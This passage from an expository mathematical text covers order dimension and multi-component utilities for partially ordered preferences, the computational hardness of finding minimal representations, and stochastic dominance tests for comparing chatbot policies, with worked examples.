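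Hiraguti's bound also limits what a small experiment can reveal. A researcher who wants to show that a rater's preference needs ten components has to ask her about at least twenty outcomes. The dimension found in a sample of outcomes will often be much lower than that of the full set. It can't be higher, because a utility compatible with the preference on the full set is also compatible on any part of it. These numbers apply to outcomes that are certain. If the options are lotteries, the utilities also have to rank averages correctly, which can take more components.

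### Infinite sets of outcomes

Constructing a utility from a realizer involves numbering the outcomes by their position in each ranking, which assumes that there are finitely many outcomes. For a countable set, compatible utilities can replace these position numbers, since Georg Cantor showed that every complete ranking of a countable set has one. Candeal concludes that a partial order on a countable set has a compatible utility with finitely many components exactly when it is the common agreement of finitely many complete rankings. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*, add that in this case the minimum number of components equals the minimum number of rankings.

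Candeal's example of a countable order with no finite representation is an infinite version of the standard example. For each whole number $k \ge 1$ there is a lower outcome $a_k$ and an upper outcome $b_k$, and $a_j$ is below $b_k$ whenever $j \ne k$. The first $n$ pairs form a standard example that needs $n$ components. This holds for every $n$, so no finite number is enough for the whole order. Infinitely many components are enough, with one for each $k$. The $k$-th component is 1 for $a_k$ and 0 for every other lower outcome, and it is 0 for $b_k$ and 1 for every other upper outcome.

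For uncountable sets, the order dimension and the number of components can be very different. The lexicographic order on safety and helpfulness is a complete ranking, so its order dimension is 1, but we saw that even a countably infinite list of components cannot represent it. The tie-breaking argument doesn't depend on the size of the set, so no finite list of components can be shorter than the order dimension. The other half of the theorem, that the order dimension is always enough components, fails because a complete ranking of an uncountable set may have no utility.

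Two proposals aim to restore the connection. Hack and colleagues allow only linear extensions that can each be represented by a utility, and call the smallest number of these needed the Debreu dimension. The Debreu dimension is countable exactly when the number of components needed is countable, but finitely many components can suffice even when the Debreu dimension is infinite. Candeal instead puts a condition on the whole set of rankings. In the form his proof uses, there must be a countable set $S$ of outcomes such that, whenever one ranking puts $x$ below $y$, some ranking (perhaps a different one) has two distinct members of $S$ in the range from $x$ up to $y$, including $x$ and $y$ themselves. The lexicographic order fails this condition because it would need two members of $S$ for every safety grade.

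Candeal also requires that every outcome have a member of $S$ at or below it in the partial order, which seems too strong. A counterexample is the set of all points $(t,-t)$ in the plane together with the point $(0,1)$, compared component by component. The two coordinates are a compatible utility, but no point $(t,-t)$ has anything below it, so $S$ would have to contain all of these uncountably many points. The construction in his proof needs the lower bounds only within each complete ranking, so the error looks repairable, and it doesn't affect his result for countable sets.

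### Whether the components are real criteria

In the questions about the medicine, a rater whose preference has dimension 3 is weighing three things, but the dimension does not always equal the number of things a rater weighs. Suppose a rater has $m$ criteria, sees exactly how each outcome does on each of them, and considers $y$ at least as good as $x$ when $y$ does at least as well on all $m$. Then her criteria are themselves a compatible utility, so the dimension is at most $m$.

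But the number of components needed can be far below $m$. Suppose an editor has a hundred poems, each with a merit that no other poem has, and can't rank any two of them. We can number the poems from 1 to 100 in any order and give poem $i$ the pair $(i,\, 101-i)$. Of any two poems, the one with the higher first component has the lower second component, so this utility is compatible. Two components, an arbitrary numbering and its reverse, are enough for a hundred merits.

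The number of components needed can be much smaller than the number of people whose preferences the order combines. Suppose $m$ annotators each rank every answer, and we record $y$ as at least as good as $x$ only if all of them agree. Each annotator's ranking gives one component, so $m$ components suffice. But if a thousand annotators rank six answers, Hiraguti's bound implies that the order they agree on needs at most three components. We also can't recover the annotators' rankings from the order. If two annotators rank four answers in exactly opposite ways, all four are incomparable, whatever ranking the first annotator holds.

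The dimension can also be too high, which may happen when a rater fails to rank two outcomes only because she can't see a difference between them. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy but can place each answer's accuracy only within a range, perhaps narrow for a short answer and wide for a long technical one. She ranks $y$ above $x$ only if $y$'s range lies entirely above $x$'s. Such an order is called an *interval order*.

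Bogart, Rabinovitch and Trotter proved in *A bound on the dimension of interval orders* (1976) that interval orders can have arbitrarily large dimension, even though there is only one criterion. Consider all ranges $[i,j]$ whose endpoints are whole numbers from 1 to $N$. For any $i<j<k$, the ranges $[i,j]$ and $[j,k]$ share the point $j$, so they are incomparable and some component must score $[i,j]$ above $[j,k]$. Label the triple $(i,j,k)$ with one such component. By Ramsey's theorem, if the number of components is fixed and $N$ is large enough, there are four numbers $i<j<k<l$ whose triples all have the same label. That component scores $[i,j]$ above $[j,k]$, and $[j,k]$ above $[k,l]$. But $[i,j]$ lies entirely below $[k,l]$, so no component of a compatible utility can score it higher. So no fixed number of components is enough for every $N$.

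However, the growth is extremely slow. Bogart and colleagues found that with whole-number endpoints from 0 to 10 the dimension is 3, and that extending the scale to 11 raises it to 4. For large orders of this kind, Keller, Trenk and Young (2020), in *Dimension of Restricted Classes of Interval Orders*, report an estimate by Füredi and colleagues. With $n$ different lengths of range, the dimension is about

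$$\log_2\log_2 n + \tfrac12 \log_2\log_2\log_2 n.$$

For a million lengths this gives a little over 5, though the true value may differ by a few. Squaring the number of lengths raises the leading term by only 1, so in practice a single blurred criterion probably adds only a handful of components.

If the blur is the same for every outcome, the order is a *semiorder*. Rabinovich (1978) showed in *The dimension of semiorders* that the dimension of a semiorder is at most 3. Suppose the rater notices a difference in quality only if it is at least 1, and no two outcomes have exactly the same quality. We can then construct three components that always work by adapting a short proof by Keller and colleagues. We divide the quality scale into blocks from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on, and write an outcome's quality as $q = k + f$, where $k$ is its block number and $f$ is the remainder.

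- The first component is $q+1$ if $k$ is even and $q$ if $k$ is odd.
- The second is $q$ if $k$ is even and $q+1$ if $k$ is odd.
- The third is $k-f$, which keeps the blocks in order but reverses the outcomes inside each block.

For example, a rater with this threshold prefers quality 1.5 to 0.2 and prefers 2.1 to both 0.2 and 0.9. She can't rank the other three pairs.

| Quality | First component | Second component | Third component |
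|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If $y$ is better than $x$ by at least 1, adding 1 to $x$ doesn't make it exceed $y$, and $y$ is in a later block, so no component reverses the preference. If two outcomes share a block, the first and third components rank them in opposite orders. If they are in neighbouring blocks and less than 1 apart, the component that adds 1 in the lower block ranks the worse outcome higher, and the third component ranks it lower.

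Keller and colleagues note that a semiorder needs three components only if it contains one of three patterns on seven outcomes. With six outcomes or fewer, two components are enough. Three components also suffice if the rater sees some outcomes exactly and the rest with one constant blur. If she has two sizes of blur, *Dimension bounds on classes of interval orders with restricted representation* (2021) gives an upper limit of five components but leaves open whether any case needs even four.

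Blur can also explain why the rater couldn't rank the kind answer about aspirin, $B$, against either the accurate one, $A$, or its improved version, $A^+$. If quality were a single scale with the wrong and cold answer $D$ at 0, $A$ at 2, $B$ at 2.6 and $A^+$ at 3.2, and she noticed only differences of at least 1, she would leave only those two pairs unranked. $B$ is 0.6 from both $A$ and $A^+$, while $A^+$ is 1.2 above $A$, so she would still prefer $A^+$ to $A$. The small-improvement test can therefore show that $A$ and $B$ aren't tied in her preferences, but it can't show that she has two criteria.

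A better test is to improve both answers. Suppose she prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and a kinder version $B^+$ to $B$, but can't rank $B^+$ against $A$, or $A^+$ against $B$. A single blurred criterion can't produce this pattern. If the top of $A$'s range is no higher than the top of $B$'s, then $A$'s range lies entirely below $B^+$'s, because $B$'s does, and she would have ranked $B^+$ above $A$. If $B$'s top is the lower one, the same argument ranks $A^+$ above $B$. Keller and colleagues report that Peter Fishburn proved this pattern is the only obstacle. An order is an interval order exactly when it contains no such pair of separate improvements.

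The test rules out a single blurred criterion, but the dimension still doesn't determine the number of criteria. Two blurred criteria can produce a standard example of any size. Suppose the rater knows only that $a_i$ lies between $0$ and $i$ on the first criterion and between $0$ and $n+1-i$ on the second, and that $b_j$ lies between $j$ and $n+1$ on the first and between $n+1-j$ and $n+1$ on the second. She prefers one outcome to another if its range is entirely higher on at least one criterion and entirely lower on neither. She then prefers $b_j$ to $a_i$ because of the first criterion when $i<j$, and because of the second when $i>j$. The ranges of $a_i$ and $b_i$ share an endpoint on each criterion, so she can't rank those two outcomes. She also can't rank the $a_i$ among themselves, because their ranges all include $0$, or the $b_j$ among themselves, because their ranges all include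 $n+1$. Her preference therefore needs $n$ components, although she has only two criteria.

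## Building a compatible utility, exactly or approximately

A compatible utility is easy to compute if the number of components doesn't matter, since the crude construction with one component per outcome always works. But Drago and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that constructing one with the fewest possible components is NP-hard.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

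The theorem follows from a result about order dimension, which is the fewest components a utility can have. Anyone who could construct a minimal utility quickly could count its components to find the dimension. But Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether an order has dimension at most $k$ is NP-complete for every $k \ge 3$. The difficulty therefore comes from order theory, not from how people express preferences.

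### Testing whether two components suffice

For $k = 2$ the question is easy. A realizer must rank every incomparable pair $x$ and $y$ both ways, with $x$ above $y$ in one ranking and $y$ above $x$ in another. These are the pair's two *placements*. Two placements clash if no linear extension satisfies both, and clashing placements must go into different rankings.

We can draw this as a graph with a dot for each placement and a line between any two that clash. If two rankings suffice, we can colour the dots red and blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The converse also holds, by a 1984 theorem of Doignon, Ducamp and Falmagne cited in *Drawing Order Diagrams Through Two-Dimension Extension* (Dürrschnabel, Hanika and Stumme, 2019), so an order has dimension at most 2 exactly when its graph has such a colouring. This direction is less obvious, because three placements can be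 jointly impossible even though no two of them clash. For example, if $x$, $y$ and $z$ are mutually incomparable, no ranking can put $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$.

A computer can find the colouring, or show that there is none, by colouring one dot red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on until it finishes or two joined dots need the same colour. In the example of the six answers about a medicine, three of the dots are the placements "$x_1$ above $x_6$", "$x_2$ above $x_4$" and "$x_3$ above $x_5$". We saw that no component can satisfy two of these, so all three dots are joined to each other and two colours aren't enough.

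### Three components or more

With two colours, the colour of one dot determines the colour of its neighbours. With three, the neighbour of a red dot can be blue or green, so an algorithm may have to try many combinations before it finds one that works. This is only an intuition for why the problem becomes hard at three, but Yannakakis proved that it does.

The problem stays hard even for orders of height two, in which no three outcomes form a chain, as with the short and long answers about the medicine. Yannakakis showed that testing whether such an order has dimension at most $k$ is NP-complete for $k \ge 4$, but left $k = 3$ open. Felsner and Mustață (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, proved that this case is NP-complete as well.

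Unless NP equals ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the dimension of a preference order on $N$ outcomes to within a factor of $N^{0.5-\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. *The Hardness of Approximating the Threshold Dimension, Boxicity and Cubicity* (2009) cites this result, which is due to Hegde and Jain. ZPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average, and few researchers expect it to equal NP. In 2013, Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai raised the factor to $N^{1-\varepsilon}$. Drago and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a compatible utility whose number of components is within this factor of the minimum.

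This is close to the worst possible result, because Hiraguti's theorem limits the dimension to $N/2$. For a million outcomes, always answering 500,000 would be wrong by a factor of at most 250,000 whenever the true dimension is at least 2, and $N^{0.9}$ is also about 250,000. (The result concerns how the factor grows with $N$, so these figures only illustrate the scale.) *Parameterized and Approximation Algorithms for Boxicity* (2012) improves slightly on always answering $N/2$, with a polynomial-time algorithm whose factor grows more slowly than $N$.

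### What the worst case leaves open

Assuming the usual conjectures, these theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works for every order, but the orders people actually hold may still be easy. Felsner and Mustață's proof, for instance, converts logic puzzles into orders, and there is no obvious reason why a rater's preferences should resemble those orders.

Some structured orders are much easier. Ortali and Tollis (2022), in *Computing Weak Dominance Drawings with Minimum Number of Fips*, use *modules*, which are sets of outcomes that all compare in the same way with everything outside the set. Suppose a chatbot produces several versions of each answer. A rater may have preferences among the versions of one answer but treat them all alike when she compares them with other answers. Each group of versions is then a module. The algorithm finds the best rankings inside each module by trying them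 all, then treats the module as a single outcome and repeats the process one level up. With $n$ outcomes, $m$ direct comparisons and at most $k$ parts at each level, testing for dimension 3 takes time of order

$$nm + n k^2 (k!)^3.$$

The factor $(k!)^3$ is about 1.7 million for $k = 5$, which is manageable, but about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for $k = 10$. So the method works well only if the order breaks up into small pieces.

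### A utility built from chains

Drago and colleagues also propose a method that runs in polynomial time but doesn't always find the minimum. After merging equally good outcomes, it has three steps:

1. Cover the outcomes with as few chains as possible. By Dilworth's theorem this takes $w$ chains, where $w$ is the width.
2. For each chain $C$, build a linear extension $L_C$ that puts every member of $C$ above all the outcomes incomparable to it.
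3. Number the outcomes from the bottom in each linear extension, and use these positions as the components.

They don't prove that the rankings in the second step always exist or that together they reproduce the order. Both facts follow from the counts we used for the width bound. As before, let $u_C(x)$ be the number of members of $C$ that $x$ is at least as good as. We rank the outcomes by $u_C$ and break ties in any way that respects the preference.

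- This ranking is a linear extension, because a better outcome never has a lower count and the tie-breaking settles equal counts.
- It puts the members of $C$ high enough. Let $c$ be the $j$-th member of $C$ from the bottom, so that $u_C(c) = j$. If $x$ is incomparable to $c$, it isn't at least as good as $c$ or any higher member of the chain. So $u_C(x) < j$, and $x$ comes below $c$.
- The $w$ rankings form a realizer. If $x$ and $y$ are incomparable, they belong to different chains. The ranking for $x$'s chain puts $x$ above $y$, and the ranking for $y$'s chain puts $y$ above $x$.

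Drago and colleagues illustrate the method with seven trajectories. In this order, $t_1$ is below $t_2$ and $t_4$, $t_3$ is below $t_7$, both $t_4$ and $t_7$ are below $t_5$, and both $t_2$ and $t_5$ are below $t_6$. The other preferences follow by transitivity. The width is 3, because $t_2$, $t_4$ and $t_7$ are mutually incomparable and three chains cover everything: $t_1, t_2, t_6$, then $t_3, t_7, t_5$, and $t_4$ on its own. The three rankings, from worst to best, are

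$$t_3, t_7, t_1, t_4, t_5, t_2, t_6; \qquad t_1, t_2, t_4, t_3, t_7, t_5, t_6; \qquad t_1, t_2, t_3, t_7, t_4, t_5, t_6.$$

| Trajectory | Counts $u_C$ for the three chains | Positions in the three rankings |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| $t_2$ | (2, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 1) |
| $t_3$ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |
| $t_4$ | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 4) |
| $t_5$ | (1, 3, 1) | (4, 5, 5) |
| $t_6$ | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 6, 6) |
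| $t_7$ | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 4, 3) |

Both columns of numbers are compatible utilities, but the positions have one more component than they need, because the first two are enough to reproduce the order. For example, $t_2 = (5,1)$, $t_4 = (3,2)$ and $t_7 = (1,4)$ are still mutually incomparable. Whether the third component is needed depends on how the method breaks a tie. In the second ranking, $t_2$ and $t_4$ both have a count of 0, and the method put $t_2$ lower. If it had put $t_4$ lower, $t_2$ would be above $t_4$ in both of the first two rankings, and we would need the third to keep them incomparable.

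The waste can be much greater. If $n$ outcomes are all incomparable, every chain has one member and the method uses $n$ components, although two suffice. A simple improvement is to break ties in the opposite order to the previous ranking, as far as the preference allows, and then drop any ranking that the others make redundant. In this example, if the first ranking is $2, 3, \dots, n, 1$, the second is its exact reverse, $1, n, \dots, 3, 2$, so we can drop all the others. The improvement takes little extra computation, but no polynomial-time refinement can come close to the minimum for every order, because the hardness of approximation applies to all such methods.

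For $N$ outcomes the original method takes time of order $N(N + w^2)$, including the time to find the chains, which Drago and colleagues do with an algorithm by Cáceres and others. The time grows like $N^2$ if the width $w$ is small, and like $N^3$ if most outcomes are mutually incomparable. $N$ is the number of trajectories, which grows exponentially with the number of stages. With the 102 million trajectories of the earlier example, $N^2$ is about $10^{16}$. The method is therefore more useful for a sample of trajectories, or for a few hundred chatbot responses, than for a whole decision problem.

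### Approximating with too few components

Another option is to fix the number of components in advance. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this number is known, arguing that the engineer only has to know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. If the number isn't known, the paper suggests inferring it from data, for example by checking how well utilities with different numbers of components predict comparisons held out from training. But a number chosen either way can be lower than the order dimension, in which case no utility with that many components is compatible with the preference.

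Such a utility can still respect every strict preference, since each component can be a linear extension. The only errors are then the incomparable pairs that the utility ranks, and we can count them. *Weak Dominance Drawings and Linear Extension Diameter* (Kornaropoulos and Tollis, 2011) introduced this measure for drawings of networks in the plane, where an error is a pair of points placed as if a path led from one to the other when none does.

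With this kind of approximation, a pair is incomparable if two components disagree about it, but it may also be incomparable if they all agree. *Multidimensional Dominance Drawings* (2019) describes how database researchers use this to check whether one point in a large network can reach another. If the rankings disagree, the first point can't reach the second, so the system needs to search the network only when they agree. A developer could similarly accept that any pair an approximate utility leaves unranked is incomparable, and use the rater's comparisons to check only the pairs it ranks.

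The six answers about the medicine need three components, and nine of their pairs are incomparable. The table compares the results of deleting the third component of Candeal's utility and of choosing two new components.

| Answer | Topics covered | Candeal's utility without its third component | Two new components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | dose | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| $x_2$ | side effects | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
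| $x_3$ | price | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| $x_4$ | dose, price | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |
| $x_5$ | dose, side effects | (4, 2) | (5, 2) |
| $x_6$ | side effects, price | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |

If one component is deleted, the remaining two wrongly rank three of the nine pairs, placing $x_2$ below both $x_1$ and $x_4$, and $x_5$ below $x_4$. The refitted components wrongly rank only one pair, $x_2$ and $x_4$. This is the best possible result, because the order has dimension 3 and any two components must therefore make at least one error. It is therefore worth refitting the remaining components after deleting one.

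A single score without ties ranks all nine pairs. If the score is the number of topics covered, it ranks three of them and wrongly ties the other six.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though some may matter much more than others. Here the one error puts the answer about side effects below the answer about dose and price. A chatbot optimised against this utility could learn to leave out side effects. By symmetry, we could choose the components so that the error falls on $x_3$ and $x_5$ instead. The utility would then put an answer about price below one about dose and side effects, which is probably less dangerous.

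### How good two components can be

Kornaropoulos and Tollis show that if a smallest realizer has $D$ rankings, some two of them leave at least $2/D$ of all the incomparable pairs unranked. The $D$ rankings don't all order an incomparable pair the same way, so at least $D-1$ of the $D(D-1)/2$ possible choices of two rankings leave that pair unranked, which is a share of at least $2/D$. Averaged over all choices, at least the same share of incomparable pairs stays unranked, so some choice must do at least that well. For the six answers, this guarantees a choice that leaves at least six pairs unranked and ranks at most three, which is what deleting a component achieved.

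By the same reasoning, if we keep $k \ge 2$ of the rankings, some choice of $k$ rankings ranks at most a fraction $1 - k/D$ of the incomparable pairs. We don't need to know the dimension, because we can start from the $w$ rankings of the chain method and replace $D$ with $w$ in the bound.

This guarantee can be very pessimistic. Consider the standard example with $n$ topics, where $a_i$ covers only topic $i$ and $b_i$ covers every topic except $i$. It has $n^2$ incomparable pairs and needs $n$ components. Now take these two rankings, from worst to best:

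$$a_2, a_3, \dots, a_n,\; b_1, a_1,\; b_3, \dots, b_n, b_2;$$
$$a_1, a_n, \dots, a_3,\; b_2, a_2,\; b_n, \dots, b_3, b_1.$$

The two components disagree about every pair of short answers, every pair of long answers, and the pairs $a_1, b_1$ and $a_2, b_2$. They wrongly rank only the other $n-2$ pairs $a_i, b_i$. With 100 topics, that is 98 of the 10,000 incomparable pairs, while the general guarantee allows up to 9,800. So a preference that needs 100 components for an exact match can lose less than 1% of its incomparable pairs when represented with two. However, every error puts the only short answer about a topic below the long answer that leaves that topic out.

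Testing whether two components can represent an order exactly is easy, but finding the best two is hard in general. The two with the fewest errors are the linear extensions that disagree about the most pairs. In *Diametral Pairs of Linear Extensions*, Brightwell and Massow (2008) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an order has two linear extensions that disagree about at least a given number of pairs. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for orders of width 3, but found no way to extend it to larger fixed widths.

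Ortali and Tollis's algorithm finds the minimum number of incomparable pairs that must be ranked, for any fixed number of components, if the order splits into small modules. It uses the fact that some optimal solution keeps each module together in every ranking, so an error between two modules ranks as many incomparable pairs as the product of their sizes. One of their examples has six modules arranged like the six answers about the medicine, with 6, 1, 2, 9, 1 and 1 members. At least one error between modules is unavoidable. An error between the modules with nine and two members ranks 18 incomparable pairs, while an error between two of the one-member modules ranks only one.

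For orders without such structure, Dürrschnabel and colleagues developed a program called DimDraw, which looks for the fewest incomparable pairs to rank so that two components can represent the result. It removes as few placements as possible from the graph of clashes until two colours are enough, then adds the opposite placements to the order. The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. They tested it on hierarchies of concepts from a textbook:

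| Order | Outcomes | Incomparable pairs | Pairs ranked by two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living beings and water | 19 | 91 | 5 (5%) |
| Drive concepts for motorcars | 24 | 147 | 29 (20%) |

A less careful search can rank many more pairs than necessary. In another of their examples, which has 103 incomparable pairs, ranking eleven well-chosen pairs is enough to leave an order that needs only two components. But the search could instead choose a set of seventeen pairs whose removal makes the original graph two-colourable, and all seventeen are needed for this. Ranking them creates new clashes, so the order still needs more than two components until an eighteenth pair is ranked.

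DimDraw is meant to draw readable diagrams. *DimFlux* (2026) reports that researchers had also tried starting with more than two components and projecting them onto the plane, which replaces the components with weighted sums of them, but in general no projection gave a satisfactory diagram. They judged the diagrams by readability, not by the number of errors. The orders were also hierarchies of concepts, so the shares of 5% and 20% are at most a rough guide to how well two components would fit a person's preferences.

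## Comparing policies when only the order of outcomes is known

A policy rarely produces the same outcome every time. The chatbot that summarises hospital letters may give one patient its best summary and the next its worst, so comparing two versions of it means comparing two probability distributions over outcomes. If we compare their averages under a compatible utility, the result depends on the sizes of the differences between outcomes, which, as we saw, the order does not determine.

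### Two compatible utilities that disagree

Drago and colleagues use three outcomes to show the problem, ranked $t_1$, $t_2$, $t_3$ from best to worst. A cautious policy produces $t_1$ and $t_2$ with probability 0.5 each. A risky policy produces $t_1$ with probability 0.8 and $t_3$ with probability 0.2.

| Utilities of $t_1, t_2, t_3$ | Cautious policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Risky policy (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
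|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both utilities are compatible with the ranking, yet the first favours the risky policy and the second favours the cautious one. (The ICML paper prints the ranking in this example backwards, which Drago and colleagues correct in the workshop version.) For any utility $u$, the risky policy's lead is

$$0.3\,\big(u(t_1)-u(t_2)\big)-0.2\,\big(u(t_2)-u(t_3)\big),$$

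so it is better exactly when the gap between $t_1$ and $t_2$ is more than two thirds of the gap between $t_2$ and $t_3$. The rater's ranking contains no information about this ratio. She could rank the two policies directly, but that would be a new preference, over lotteries.

### Dominance under every compatible utility

Drago and colleagues therefore compare policies under all compatible utilities. For a complete ranking (Definition 5.1), policy $\pi$ *weakly dominates* $\pi'$ if its expected utility is at least as high under every compatible utility, and *strictly dominates* it if its expected utility is higher under every one. Definition 5.2 extends this to partial orders, where $\pi$ must do at least as well as $\pi'$ in every component of every compatible utility. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy strictly dominates it (Definition 5.3).

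Under these definitions, some policies are incomparable even if the rater can rank all outcomes. The paper's second example has four outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and two policies that give them probabilities $(0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1)$. With utilities $4, 3, 2, 1$, the first policy's expected utility is 0.2 higher than the second's, but with utilities $10, 9, 8, 1$ it is 0.4 lower, so neither policy dominates the other.

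### A test for complete rankings

Nobody can check infinitely many utilities one by one, but for a complete ranking there is a short test. Number the outcomes from 1 (best) to $N$ (worst), and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ give to outcome $i$. Let

$$S_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)$$

be the amount by which $\pi$ is more likely than $\pi'$ to produce one of the best $n$ outcomes. Theorem 5.1 states that $\pi$ weakly dominates $\pi'$ if and only if no $S_n$ is negative, and that the dominance is strict if some $S_n$ is also positive.

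To prove this, replace each $p_i-q_i$ by $S_i-S_{i-1}$, with $S_0=0$, and collect the terms that contain the same $S_n$. This is summation by parts. Since $S_N=0$, it gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}u(i)(p_i-q_i)=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\big(u(n)-u(n+1)\big)\,S_n .$$

The left side is the amount by which $\pi$'s expected utility exceeds the other policy's. Every gap $u(n)-u(n+1)$ is positive because the utility is compatible. So if no $S_n$ is negative, $\pi$'s expected utility is at least as high as the other policy's under every compatible utility, and if some $S_n$ is also positive, it is strictly higher. If some $S_k$ is negative, there is a compatible utility with a gap of 1 between outcomes $k$ and $k+1$ and tiny gaps everywhere else. The sum is then close to $S_k$, so $\pi$ has the lower expected utility.

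In the example with three outcomes, the sums for the risky policy against the cautious one are 0.3 and −0.2. In the example with four, they are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. Both sequences change sign, so neither policy dominates the other in either example.

The theorem is correct, but the proof by Drago and colleagues needs small repairs. They use a utility that ties the best $n$ outcomes, which isn't compatible with a strict ranking, though adding tiny gaps fixes this. They also claim that $u(1)(p_1-q_1)\ge u(2)(p_2-q_2)$ whenever the sums are nonnegative. This fails if, for example, the policies are equally likely to produce the best outcome, $\pi$ is more likely to produce the second best, and $u(2)$ is positive.

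Economists and statisticians call this condition *first-order stochastic dominance*. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) also defines it by requiring that every increasing function have at least as high an expected value under the dominating distribution. For numbers, this means comparing cumulative distribution functions, as the sums $S_n$ do. The test takes one pass through the list of outcomes.

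### Partial orders and upward-closed sets

For partial orders, $\pi$ weakly dominates $\pi'$ if and only if it does so under every ranking in every realizer (Theorem 5.2). Every linear extension belongs to some realizer, so this is equivalent to requiring the test with cumulative sums to succeed for every linear extension of the order (Theorem 5.3).

There is a simpler way to put this. An *upward-closed set* contains everything preferred to any of its members. The best $n$ outcomes of a linear extension always form such a set, because anything preferred to a member ranks higher still. Conversely, given an upward-closed set, we can rank its members first and everything else afterwards, respecting the preference within each part. Nothing outside the set is preferred to a member, so this ranking is a linear extension. The sets that Theorem 5.3 tests are therefore exactly the upward-closed sets,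 and $\pi$ weakly dominates $\pi'$ if and only if

$$P_\pi(U)\ \ge\ P_{\pi'}(U)\quad\text{for every upward-closed set } U.$$

The patient in the earlier example ranks summary $a$ first and $d$ last and can't compare $b$ with $c$. The current chatbot produces $a, b, c, d$ with probabilities $(0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2)$. The developers have two possible updates, which would change these probabilities to $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ or $(0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)$. There are four upward-closed sets to check, apart from the empty set and the set of all four summaries.

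| Upward-closed set | Current chatbot | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $a, b$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| $a, c$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first update dominates the current chatbot. The second doesn't, because it is less likely to produce $a$ or $c$. However, its lead under a single score $u$ is

$$0.1\,\big(u(a)+u(b)-2u(c)\big),$$

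which is positive whenever $b$ scores higher than $c$. If the developers' reward model happens to put $b$ above $c$, it will rate the second update as an improvement, however the rest of its scores turn out. If it puts $c$ above $b$, the result depends on whether $c$ scores above or below the midpoint between $a$ and $b$.

*Detecting stochastic dominance for poset-valued random variables* (Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin, 2017) explains the condition using poverty statistics. When poverty involves health and education as well as income, some people can't be ranked against each other. Any upward-closed set is then a reasonable definition of "not poor", since anyone better off than a person in the set is also in it. One country does at least as well as another if its share of people who aren't poor is at least as high under every such definition. Similarly, each upward-closed set of summaries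 is a possible standard for an acceptable summary, and the first update's summaries meet every such standard at least as often as the current chatbot's.

The dominance that Drago and colleagues present as new is the standard notion of stochastic dominance on a partially ordered set. Testing all order-preserving functions is equivalent to testing all upward-closed sets, a result that Schollmeyer and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by Erich Lehmann.

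### Two shortcuts that fail

Comparing policies on the components of a single compatible utility can miss differences between them. Suppose one chatbot produces $a$ half of the time and $d$ the other half, while another produces $b$ and $c$ equally often. With the utility $d=(0,0)$, $b=(1,0)$, $c=(0,1)$, $a=(1,1)$, both have an expected utility of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each component also has the same distribution for both, since each chatbot produces a complete summary half of the time and a readable one half of the time. But the first chatbot is more likely to produce $a$, and the second is certain to avoid $d$. Neither dominates the other, and some compatible utilities favour the first while others favour the second.

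Applying the cumulative test to the rankings in a single realizer can also go wrong. Add a fifth summary $e$ that is better than $d$ and worse than $a$ but incomparable to $b$ and $c$. Two rankings, $a, b, e, c, d$ and $a, c, e, b, d$ from best to worst, form a realizer. Compare a policy that produces each summary with probability 0.2 and one with these probabilities:

$$a: 0.3,\quad b: 0.25,\quad c: 0.25,\quad e: 0.05,\quad d: 0.15.$$

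This second policy has cumulative probabilities of 0.3, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.85 in both rankings, against 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the first, so it passes. But it produces $a$ or $e$ with probability only 0.35, against 0.4 for the first policy, so it is worse under a score that gives $e$ almost the same value as $a$, and $b$ and $c$ barely more than $d$. A realizer may therefore not be enough to compare policies, even though it reproduces the order of outcomes.

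### Whether dominance is hard to check

A partial order on $N$ outcomes can have as many as $N!$ linear extensions, so applying Theorem 5.3 by listing them is impractical unless $N$ is small. Drago and colleagues say they have no polynomial-time algorithm for partial orders and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

Using upward-closed sets instead of linear extensions can reduce the number of cases to check, but there may still be too many. Twenty mutually incomparable outcomes have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ linear extensions but only about a million upward-closed sets. For seven yes-or-no criteria, which give 128 outcomes, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculate that there are at least 69 billion upward-closed sets.

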